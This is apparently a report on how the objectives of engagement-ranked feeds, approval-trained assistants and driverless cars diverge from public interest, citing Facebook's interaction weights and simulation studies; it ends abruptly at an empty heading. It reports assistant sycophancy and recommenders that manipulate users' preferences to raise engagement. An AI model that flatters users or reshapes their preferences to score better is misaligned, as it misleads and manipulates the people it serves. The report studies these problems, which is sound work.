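# Misaligned objectives in privately built AI systems that serve the public at scale

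## The systems, their objectives and what the public interest means here

In a 2018 note, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, said the company's research showed that the closer a post came to breaking the site's rules, the more people engaged with it, even when they said afterwards that they disliked it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide to feed design by people from universities, industry and civil society, uses the note to show what can go wrong when a platform ranks posts by expected engagement. Engagement means recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and return visits.

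The objective of an AI system is the quantity that its makers build or train it to maximise or minimise. Makers can seldom measure what they care about, so they choose a measurable proxy, such as clicks in place of value to the user. An objective is misaligned when pursuing it leaves users, bystanders or society worse off than a feasible alternative would. This applies to many kinds of software, but this report covers social media feeds, conversational assistants and driverless cars, which private companies run for the general public. The company sets the objective, and most of the people who live with the results never see it. The position is different for internal systems, which an organisation's staff operate for its own work, and for industrial systems, which run physical processes on controlled sites with trained workers.

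These systems serve very large numbers of people. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives an average of 3.64 billion daily users for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp together, including people who only send messages and never open a feed. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. That may be too high, since people with several accounts or devices can count more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out. Google's rival assistant, Gemini, has reached 1 billion users, according to the chief executive quoted in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At this scale, even rare failures can affect many people. If an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users gave damaging advice to one in ten thousand of them, it would affect 120,000 people a week.

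Driverless cars are far fewer, but their number is growing fast. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by spring 2026, in about ten American cities, according to Oh at Sherwood News. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the company has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Ride counts understate the number of people affected, because everyone who walks, cycles or drives near one of these cars also depends on how it behaves.

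### How a feed ranks posts

A large platform holds far more posts than it can examine closely for each user, so it selects them in steps. Moehring and colleagues describe four stages. First, the platform removes posts that break its rules. A quick search then picks out candidates from what may be billions of items. Next, a model scores each candidate for that user. Finally, a last pass adjusts the order, for instance to avoid a run of posts from one source. The objective enters mainly at the scoring stage.

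In the traditional design, models predict how likely the user is to take each of several actions on a post. The platform multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, its ranking weight, and adds up the results:

score = (weight for likes × chance of a like) + (weight for replies × chance of a reply) + …

Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A friend's holiday photograph, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A post insulting a politician, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and ranks above it. If the company cuts the weight on replies to 2, the photograph scores 0.12 and the insult 0.10, so the same user sees the same two posts in the opposite order.

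Some platforms use a neural network to produce the score directly. The company still has to assign a value to each kind of past behaviour before it can train the network on that behaviour, so the values it chooses become part of the training data, where outsiders will find them harder to read.

A platform can supplement or replace engagement in this sum with other signals, such as a prediction of how the user would answer "Is this item worth your time?" or a penalty for posts that look like spam. The choice of signals is partly between revealed preference, which a company infers from behaviour, and stated preference, which people report when asked. Moehring and colleagues also sort signals by how deliberate and how clear they are. Resharing a link without opening it is quick and impulsive. A comment takes more effort but is ambiguous, since people comment both on posts they enjoy and on posts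 that infuriate them. A survey answer is clearer, but a platform can collect only a limited number.

Advertising gives companies a reason to prefer the plentiful signals, because more time on the platform means more advertisements sold. According to Moehring and colleagues, TikTok's two key metrics are retention and time spent, while X ranks for likes, reposts and replies. They also point to the figures managers use to judge the team that sets the formula's weights. A team rewarded for raising usage this quarter will tend to keep whichever weights raise usage, however sensible the formula's list of signals looks.

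### How an assistant learns from approval

An assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. That makes it fluent but not especially helpful. So the company asks people to compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one, and uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores, r, that the reward model gives them:

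chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. The company then trains the assistant by trial and error to write answers that score highly. It usually subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, since the reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones people compared.

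Companies can add live feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. They also use rewards that do not depend on anyone's approval, such as whether a program passes its tests. Other rewards come from an AI grader that checks answers against written principles. But there is no pass-or-fail test for advice about a quarrel with a sister or whether to quit a job, so training on such questions is likely to rely more on approval.

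Approval is a proxy for accuracy and good advice. People usually judge an answer when they read it, before they have acted on it and often without the knowledge to check it. If they tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on their approval will produce more agreement. An assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because of it.

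### How a driverless car chooses a manoeuvre

The software in a driverless car estimates what is around the car, predicts where the other road users will go and then plans a path. In a common design the planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and scores each with a cost function. (Engineers who prefer to maximise use a reward function, which is the same idea with the sign reversed.) Much simplified:

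cost = (a × delay) + (b × discomfort) + (c × rule-breaking) + (d × risk of collision)

The car takes the path with the lowest total penalty, and the planner repeats the calculation several times a second. Engineers can turn some terms into absolute limits, so that saving time never justifies driving at a pedestrian. They cannot do that with every risk, because a car that accepted no risk to save time would never leave the kerb. The numbers in the formula therefore determine how much room the car gives a wobbling cyclist, or how long it waits for someone at a crossing who might step out.

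Many newer planners learn part of this from recordings of human driving and from practice in simulation. Their objective then includes imitating the recorded drivers, including their bad habits unless the engineers filter those out. Separate software decides which car goes to which customer and where empty cars wait.

The three kinds of system get their signal from different sources. A feed's signal comes from what users do, and much of an assistant's comes from what users and paid raters approve of. A car's formula comes mostly from engineers, and the person most exposed to a mistake in it may be a pedestrian.

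### Whose interest

"The public interest" covers three things that can move in different directions.

One sense of the public interest is the user's considered interest, or what a person would want on reflection. This can differ from behaviour, as when someone watches short videos until two in the morning and regrets it at seven. Moehring and colleagues use the term "long-term user value" for outcomes that fit people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) separates behaviour, preference and value, and adds that exposure to a feed may reshape people's values over time. If so, stated preference is still a better guide than clicks, but it isn't neutral, because a survey of long-standing users partly measures the feed's effect on them.

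Another is the interest of people who are affected by a system but don't use it. A person whose private photographs spread through a feed may have no account there. Economists call such a harm an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. A less dramatic example is driverless taxis that take up road space while carrying no passengers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in a state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and that nearly half the miles its cars now drive carry no passenger.

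The public interest also includes shared goods, such as safe roads or informed debate, which no individual owns and which many small effects can together damage. Researchers who study feeds often measure one part of this damage through affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

The empty taxis show two of these interests in conflict. Cars that wait near likely customers reach them sooner, but keeping the cars there takes driving that adds to everyone else's traffic. Some empty driving is unavoidable, since a car has to reach whoever ordered it, so we cannot tell from the mileage figure alone how much a different dispatch rule would save. Feeds produce a harder conflict. A committed partisan may want, even on calm reflection, a feed full of posts ridiculing the other party. Ranking by stated preference would give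 that user what they want, but it might make public debate worse.

### Misalignment, malfunction and misuse

A system malfunctions when it fails at its own objective, as when the car's sensors miss a cyclist or the feed's model predicts likes badly. In misuse, someone uses a working system to do harm, as when a fraudster has an assistant write convincing fake letters from a bank. A system with a misaligned objective can cause harm while working exactly as designed, without anyone intending it. Lerman calls this "functional misalignment" in feeds, where the platform accurately predicts behaviour that diverges from what people value.

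The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better sensors will not help if the cost function penalises near misses too lightly, and banning fraudsters will not change a formula that rewards posts for provoking replies. Real incidents, though, tend to have a mix of causes. A scam post may spread because a swindler wrote it to provoke replies, the ranking weights favour replies and the spam filter missed it. If any one of these had been absent, the post might not have spread.

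Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a failure came from a malfunction or from the system's objective. In January 2026 American safety investigators were looking into a series of incidents in Austin in which Waymo cars drove improperly near stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) quotes the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that a software release had addressed the problem, though not completely, because each situation involving a bus is different. The cars may have failed to recognise that a bus had stopped for children, which would be a malfunction, or they may have recognised it and the planner scored passing as acceptable, which would point to the objective. A software release could repair either fault, so the release does not show which one occurred.

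### What a claim of misalignment has to establish

Anyone who claims that a system's objective is misaligned has three questions to answer:

1. What does the system optimise?
2. How does optimising it change the system's behaviour?
3. Are people worse off than they would be under a feasible alternative?

Neither a company's slogan nor its business model settles the first question. A firm that earns its money from advertising has a motive to maximise viewing time, which is some reason to suspect that it does, but the formula may include other terms, and the weights may have changed recently. The most direct evidence comes from inspecting code and company documents, including those that lawsuits bring to light.

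The second question is hard to answer because the system's contribution is difficult to separate from people's own tastes. Zuckerberg called the pull of near-forbidden posts a "natural pattern". Moehring and colleagues reject the word "natural", arguing that ranking shapes what creators make and so what there is to engage with. Both could be partly right, since people may have a taste for such posts and a feed that rewards the taste may multiply the supply. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment that shows how strongly ranking alone can affect popularity. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads, and songs that got ahead early stayed ahead. Quality, measured in a separate group, was a poor guide to which songs became hits, and the hits varied widely between identical set-ups. Formal models, training experiments and audits bear on this question. An audit is a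 study that records what a deployed system shows or does, usually without the company's help.

The answer to the third question depends on what the system is compared with. Critics and legislators often compare feeds with a chronological list, newest first. Moehring and colleagues think this is a poor benchmark because it rewards whoever posts most often, and would rather compare today's feeds with ones built around long-term value. An objective could look harmless next to a chronological feed but harmful next to one built around long-term value. An assistant might be compared with a search engine, a knowledgeable friend, or the same model trained with less weight on approval.

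Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers, and on the companies' figures the cars are much safer. Waymo (2026) analysed more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026 and found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. An update that Waymo (2026) posted in September, when the total had reached 270 million miles, gives 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The analysis is the company's own, but differences this large would remain even after substantial corrections. They are strong evidence that replacing human drivers with these cars makes people safer. They do not show whether the cost function is as good as it could be, because a Waymo that gives more weight to risk and takes slightly longer trips is also a feasible alternative. The most direct evidence on this third question comes from field experiments, which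 randomly assign real users to different versions of a system in ordinary use. Where nobody has run one, the evidence has to come from studies of users, crash investigations and comparisons between cases.

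## Theory: why a private objective departs from the public interest

A company's objective can differ from the interests of the people it affects for at least four reasons. The objective may leave out something that matters, or rely on behaviour that misrepresents what users want. The system may change its users so that they become easier to satisfy. The company may earn more from results that are worse for other people.

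One feed could have all four problems at once. Each explanation depends on assumptions that may not hold for a given system. The modeller assumes an objective, then works out how a system with that objective would behave and who would be worse off if the assumptions were true. The model is therefore not evidence of what Instagram or ChatGPT optimises.

### What the objective leaves out

Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, calls will get shorter, partly because some staff will hang up on difficult customers.

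A small example shows how this can happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a feed shows a user 100 posts a day, of which *a* are entertaining and *b* are informative, and that each extra post of either kind adds less than the one before:

true value = √a + √b, where a + b = 100

The company measures only the entertainment, so its proxy is √a. With 20 entertaining posts the true value is 13.4. It rises to 14.1 at 50 posts, then falls to 13.4 at 80 and 10 at 100, while the proxy rises throughout. An analyst who surveyed users as the feed went from 20 to 50 entertaining posts would find value and proxy rising together, and might reasonably conclude that the proxy works. Most of the loss comes late. Replacing the last informative post lowers the true value by 0.95, more than the 0.73 gained from the first thirty swaps.

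Including even a crude measure of the missing part helps a good deal. If the company maximises √a + 0.5√b, which gives informative posts half the weight they deserve, it will choose 80 entertaining posts and 20 informative ones. The user then gets 13.4, or 95% of the maximum. The exact figure depends on the square roots, but the distinction between leaving something out and giving it too little weight applies generally. This distinction matters for driverless cars because their cost functions include the risk of collision, so any dispute is about how much weight that risk gets.

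*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The paper proves that, in this model, if the system keeps pursuing its objective, the designer ends up worse off than at the start, with no limit to how much worse, whichever attributes the objective covers.

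The result requires two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. This holds if, for instance, each attribute brings diminishing returns on the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. The example of the 100 posts fails the second condition because the number of informative posts can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited. Whether a real harm has such a floor is a factual question, and a user's health or a country's trust in its elections may be able to fall much further.

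Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A feed that maximises only revenue and engagement quality scores about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. A chronological feed that began with 1 on each of those two attributes and 7 on each of the others would have totalled 16, so optimisation would have lowered the true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually led to a loss.

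The paper also proposes two remedies. If the system could hold every omitted attribute steady, any rise in the proxy would be a real gain, but this is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed. The designer could instead revise the objective often, each time including whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lowers omitted attributes only when doing so raises the proxy. A designer who combined both remedies would eventually reach the best possible state.

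A model with a fixed objective is too pessimistic about companies, because they revise their ranking weights. But revision as a remedy depends on the designer also being the person whose welfare counts. When a company revises a feed, it will first notice the problems that hurt the company, and harm to people outside it may persist through many revisions.

### When behaviour misreports what people want

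A company could harm its users even if its only motive were their welfare. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps, so the host kindly refills it. This would have been right if the bowl had held salad, but the guest is hoping that somebody will take the crisps away.

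Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that it may lose control once inside. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *v*, the average value of a post while the reflective self is still interested
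- *W*, what the same time would be worth elsewhere
- *q*, the chance after each post that the reflective self still wants more
- *p*, the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness"

A visit has two phases. The user first reads posts with real interest, then goes on reading until a post fails to hook the impulsive self. Adding the phases together gives the averages:

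posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so interest lasts for ten posts on average. It shows what happens as the company makes its posts more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts read | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

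Beyond the last row, a visit leaves the user worse off, so the reflective self stops opening the app. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the highest engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

Users of a feed with no moreishness would also read 19 posts a visit if the posts held their real interest that long, but their net benefit would be 19 instead of 1. A company that looks only at the length of visits can't tell the two feeds apart, however many visits it records.

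If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, a company that maximises engagement will come close to maximising welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content differs from the best content, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have been enough. This can happen even when users have no impulsive self, and an assistant that spread a simple answer over five replies would have the same fault.

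Kleinberg and colleagues' model is limited because it assumes that users' tastes stay fixed and that users know how much a visit will benefit them on average, which many people probably don't. It also assumes that a person's reflective self correctly judges what is good for them. That seems right for someone who regrets watching three hours of videos, but less so for someone who resolves to watch only lectures and would be happier with some comedy.

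To apply the model, a company would ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with the time they spent. The gap is an estimate of the app's moreishness. Minimising this gap would be a poor goal, because someone who has given up the app altogether also has no regretted time. The company can instead use it to judge whether people stay because they value the app or because they find it hard to stop, and so how far to trust its engagement figures.

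### Systems that change their users

A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but its score also improves if its users become easier to predict, either because their interests change or because the unpredictable ones leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a system to cause such changes. The incentive exists but stays hidden under ordinary training, which scores each prediction on its own and so gives no credit for having made later users more predictable.

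They then added an outer layer of training that ran 20 copies of a system side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the weakest with duplicates of the strongest. Although the objective was still accuracy, a copy whose earlier choices had made its present users easier to predict would now tend to survive.

Krueger and colleagues tried this on a simulated news recommender. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 paired trials, the outer layer produced more accurate recommenders but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. In many runs, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, the outer layer caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. Moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that none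 could benefit from its own influence, worked as a remedy in simpler tests but not here.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares two recommenders explicitly trained for engagement, one short-sighted and concerned only with the user's next choice, the other trained to get as much engagement as possible over a whole series of choices. The simulated users tended to drift towards preferences that were easy to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain by steering users towards those tastes. The paper scores the same choices by the preferences users had at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by those they would have developed under random recommendations.

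| Recommender | Preferences at the time (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scores highest on engagement but falls far behind on the other two measures. It changed people's preferences and then satisfied the new ones. Training for the system in the last row also rewarded serving the initial and undisturbed preferences, so its high scores on those measures are expected. Its loss of engagement, about 30%, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would have good reason to refuse it.

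The experiments show that a company can create the problem just by changing how it trains a system or how far ahead the system optimizes, without changing what it measures. Krueger and colleagues add that training on human approval carries the same risk, since one way to get more approval is to change the people who give it. Neither experiment is evidence that real feeds change people, because Krueger and colleagues built the influence into their simulation, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded.

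It is also hard to say which changes in preference are bad. Someone who comes to love jazz because a feed kept recommending it has shifted away from their initial preferences, but most of us would call that a good result. Carroll and colleagues accept this and don't want a system that freezes people's tastes. They propose that designers investigate any large shift before releasing a system, without assuming that the shift is harmful.

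### What the company earns money from

The problems so far can arise even if a company doesn't put profit before its users. Pursuing profit adds others, one of which also occurs in ordinary employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Supporters of such pay expect the teacher to work harder, while critics expect the teacher to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't measure.

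In their model, the burden on the worker depends on total effort, so stronger pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. The harder one task is to measure, then, the weaker the reward should be for any task that competes with it. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the employer can measure part of the work well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. By this reasoning, a company that can count clicks precisely but can barely measure users' long-term interests should be wary of giving its ranking team a bonus for clicks.

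That conclusion assumes an employer who wants the unmeasured work done and suffers when it isn't. A school wants curious pupils, but a company that sells advertising may lose very little when its users sleep badly. If so, a better measure of sleep would not change its behaviour. With the earlier numbers from Kleinberg and colleagues' model and one advertisement for every five posts, raising moreishness from 0 to 0.9 nearly doubles the advertisements each visit delivers, while the user's benefit drops from 10 to 1. A subscription business gets the same monthly fee however long visits last, so it has less reason to lengthen them, though it still has a reason to make cancelling feel difficult.

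Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. That suits a factory where one worker runs the machines and another maintains them. It is harder with a feed, because a single ranking formula determines both how long people stay and what they see. Two teams could argue over the formula's weights, but someone would have to settle the argument, and that person's incentives would then matter most.

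Externalities are a simpler problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that sending an empty driverless taxi to wait outside a busy station earns the company an extra $1 but delays 40 other drivers, at a cost of five cents each. The company will send the car because it doesn't bear the other drivers' total loss of $2. A congestion charge of $2 would stop the company from sending it.

Crashes are different, because an injured pedestrian can sue and a regulator can order a recall. The company therefore pays for part of the harm from a crash, but for almost none of the delay from a slightly longer queue at the lights. If this is right, we should expect the objectives of driverless taxis to be worst aligned on small, widely spread nuisances such as empty mileage and blocked lanes, and much better aligned on serious injuries. The problem is worse for feeds, because it is hard to prove that a particular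 ranking formula damaged public debate, and even harder to make the company pay for the damage.

Competition can stop even a well-meaning company from changing a harmful objective. Suppose two companies run rival feeds, and each could cut the weight its feed gives to angry replies. If both do, each earns 10. If neither does, each earns 8. If only one does, it earns 6 and its rival earns 13, because users and advertisers move to the livelier feed. Each company earns more by keeping the weight high, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both cut it than if neither did. A rule that bound both companies would solve the problem, and a legal settlement whose terms depend on what rivals do might also solve it.

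This argument assumes that the restrained company loses business. It probably would over a week, since angry replies bring people back, but over two years it might gain business if people grew tired of quarrelling and moved to the calmer feed. Experiments that make language models compete for simulated audiences test part of this mechanism, but only field experiments or real market data can show how restraint affects the business of a company running an actual feed.

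### Will dissatisfied users leave?

Critics of all these arguments reply that nobody has to use Instagram or ride in a Waymo. They argue that people would go elsewhere if an objective made them worse off, so companies' fear of losing users should keep objectives roughly in line with what users want.

This objection is stronger in Kleinberg and colleagues' model than it may first seem. With one feed and no rival, the company can raise moreishness until the user gains nothing, because the user would leave only if the value of a visit fell below zero. If a rival offers visits worth 6, the first company must offer at least 6 too, which in the earlier example means cutting moreishness from 0.909 to 0.8. If the two kept outbidding each other, moreishness would fall to zero and users would get the full 10.

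Competition has this benefit only if the reflective self chooses between the apps. If the impulsive self chooses, by tapping whichever app seems to offer the quickest reward, the same competition increases moreishness. Whether competition helps or harms users therefore depends on how people choose an app when they pick up the phone, which is a question theory cannot settle.

People may also keep using a product they wish did not exist. Suppose a student values her evenings at 20 if nobody at her university uses a certain app, at 10 if everyone including her uses it, and at −30 if everyone except her does. She would demand 40 to give the app up alone, so an economist who asked only that question would conclude that it benefits her greatly. Yet she would be better off by 10 if it vanished. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern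 in experiments that asked college students about TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms made the students better off. Once the researchers counted the cost to people who don't use them, the overall effect was negative. An earlier version of the study (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

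This is strong evidence against treating continued use as proof of benefit, at least among students. It is weaker evidence about objectives, because a chronological Instagram might be just as much of a trap if everyone's friends were on it. The finding concerns the platforms' existence and leaves open how much of the harm comes from how they rank posts.

When users leave, their departure can even hide the problem. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, the recommender's accuracy rose partly because users it served badly stopped coming. A company that tracked accuracy, or satisfaction among current users, would have seen an improvement. Some of the people harmed are not users and so cannot leave, such as a cyclist who shares the road with the taxis.

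Users of an AI assistant would first have to notice that something was wrong. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community that chooses between an assistant trained to win approval and one that weighs the harm of each request and sometimes refuses. The approval-seeking assistant is deliberately extreme and does not represent any actual product. The careful assistant can displace it only if people can later recognise bad results, tell one another about them and remember them. It must also pass a critical share of users, or people drift back to the assistant that pleases them. Once past that share, it almost certainly takes over, provided that this happens before some shared resource, such as trust or patience, runs out.

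Some of these conditions seem hard to meet for advice about private life. Someone who quits a job on an assistant's encouragement will never see what would have happened otherwise, and may not want to discuss it. The conditions are easier to meet for computer code, because users can see whether it runs. Lewis-Sandy also finds that a community can become stuck with the careful assistant once everyone uses it, so if its makers have measured harm wrongly, the market will not correct the error.

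### Does better prediction make things worse?

Engineers often respond to complaints about a feed by trying to predict behaviour more accurately. Lerman argues that this may speed up the damage. If a company aims at the wrong target, more click data only gives it more of the wrong signal, and even a system that predicts engagement perfectly will do harm. The argument is conceptual and has no new data behind it, but we can test it against the models.

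It holds only over part of the range. In the example of the 100 posts, a weak system stuck at 50 entertaining posts serves its user better than a powerful one that reaches 100, but a system stuck at 20 would serve its user better if it improved. In the model of the two selves, raising moreishness from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the user's benefit from 6 to 1, whereas a company whose content is all salad could make everybody happier by improving its predictions. Krueger and colleagues' threshold of 60% accuracy also fits Lerman's warning, though in an artificial setting.

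So the argument is most convincing for a mature feed that has already made the easy gains, and weakest for driverless cars. A car that predicts a pedestrian's path more accurately will usually injure fewer people, even if its engineers have set the weight on collisions too low. What a company predicts also matters. A better forecast of how users would answer a survey about their time differs from a better forecast of their clicks, and Lerman, too, wants platforms to ask people about their reflective preferences.

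Lerman claims, more boldly, that adding terms to an engagement objective cannot protect some values, such as the stability of people's preferences, and that protecting them requires limits on the feedback loop itself. Carroll and colleagues' penalty looks like a counterexample, since it added such terms and preferences shifted much less. Lerman could fairly answer that they simulated users one at a time, while the instability comes from millions of people influencing one another. A simulation with users who copy and provoke each other would be a better test. Until someone runs one, the claim that extra terms can't work seems too strong.

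### Do assistant developers have a conflict of interest?

A fiduciary is someone who must use power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit, as a trustee does with a trust fund. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies owe this kind of duty to people who use their assistants over long periods. The company controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, and users cannot check those choices. Users also come to rely on the assistant as they tell it more about themselves.

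Lange acknowledges that those facts are not enough, because an employer also has power over employees without being their fiduciary. A fiduciary must also have undertaken to act in the other person's interest. On Lange's account, a company does this by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned for the user, even if the small print denies it. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details would qualify. Critics are most likely to reject the claim that such a design amounts to an undertaking, since many products are friendly and we don't usually think a cheerful shop assistant has promised to put our interests first. Lange's comparison with an adviser becomes more plausible as the relationship gets longer and more personal.

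If the duty exists, whether training creates a conflict of interest depends largely on which metrics the company uses. Lange sees no conflict in feedback that tracks real benefit to users. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect proxy for that benefit, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal when the company knows the proxy is failing but doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Training on metrics tied to retention or revenue is itself a conflict of interest.

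A conflict of interest is a breach even if it harms nobody. A trustee who puts the fund's money into her own business has done wrong even if the business thrives, because no one can rely on the judgment of someone with a stake in the outcome. The company must remove the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise it, for example by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training, and by letting independent reviewers see the records. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange thinks neutralising will be harder here than in medicine or finance. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but a commercial assistant may be trained partly to increase engagement.

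Lange asserts that for commercial assistants the engagement metric is also the target of optimisation. Much of the argument depends on this factual claim. Yet the standard training method uses people's approval of answers, which falls under Lange's milder category and produces sycophancy in a charity's assistant as readily as in a company's. To show disloyalty, we would need evidence that a company trained on retention, or that it knew its approval scores were misleading and kept them for the sake of usage.

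In 2019 the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to earlier proposals to make all digital platforms fiduciaries. They pointed to the conflict built into the companies' business, the difficulty of enforcing such duties at scale, and the danger that the label would displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the idea to assistants in long relationships with their users, proposing changes inside companies, and offering these as an addition to regulation and competition policy. This answers the concern about regulation fairly well but does less about the built-in conflict, since by Lange's own account the proposed safeguards will work only if engineers find a way to separate engagement from what the assistant optimises.

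Whether a company has met the duty is also a narrower question than whether its objective is misaligned. A breach may leave nobody worse off, and a company that honours the duty can still leave people other than the user worse off. For example, an assistant may be serving its user loyally when it helps them write a persuasive, one-sided complaint to a former partner's employer. The former partner has no relationship with the company on which to base a claim.

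## Reading the objective: ranking code, driving reward functions and company post-mortems

Theorists have to assume an objective before working out its effects, but the real objectives of some systems are at least partly written down. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave Congress a large collection of the company's internal documents. X has published the code behind its main feed. OpenAI has described how one update to ChatGPT went wrong, and researchers who train driving systems publish their reward functions.

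These documents are better evidence of what a system optimises than of whether it causes harm, because a formula with worrying weights might still produce a feed that people are glad to have.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Late in 2017 people on Facebook were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, and the company wanted to reverse the decline. It invented a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave points to each kind of interaction, and set the News Feed to raise it. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the internal documents, gives the scale for the first half of 2018:

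| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Roughly, a comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words. Facebook multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes before any multiplier. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the same figures, except that it puts an RSVP at 30 points. These are the weights of the metric Facebook used to judge its feed. The ranking formula that served the metric may have had other terms.

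Facebook's staff set the point values in little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments to predict how many new posts the people who received them would write. The 30 points for a comment therefore partly reflected how well comments got people to post again. The calculation did not obviously account for a comment's effect on everyone else reading the thread.

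The scale did not always follow the surveys, either. Many people told Facebook that they cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. A reshare with a few words added still earned the maximum. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook valued an emoji reaction at five likes because it suggested that a post had made a greater emotional impression. At first, the angry face counted as much as any other emoji reaction.

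### What Facebook's staff found

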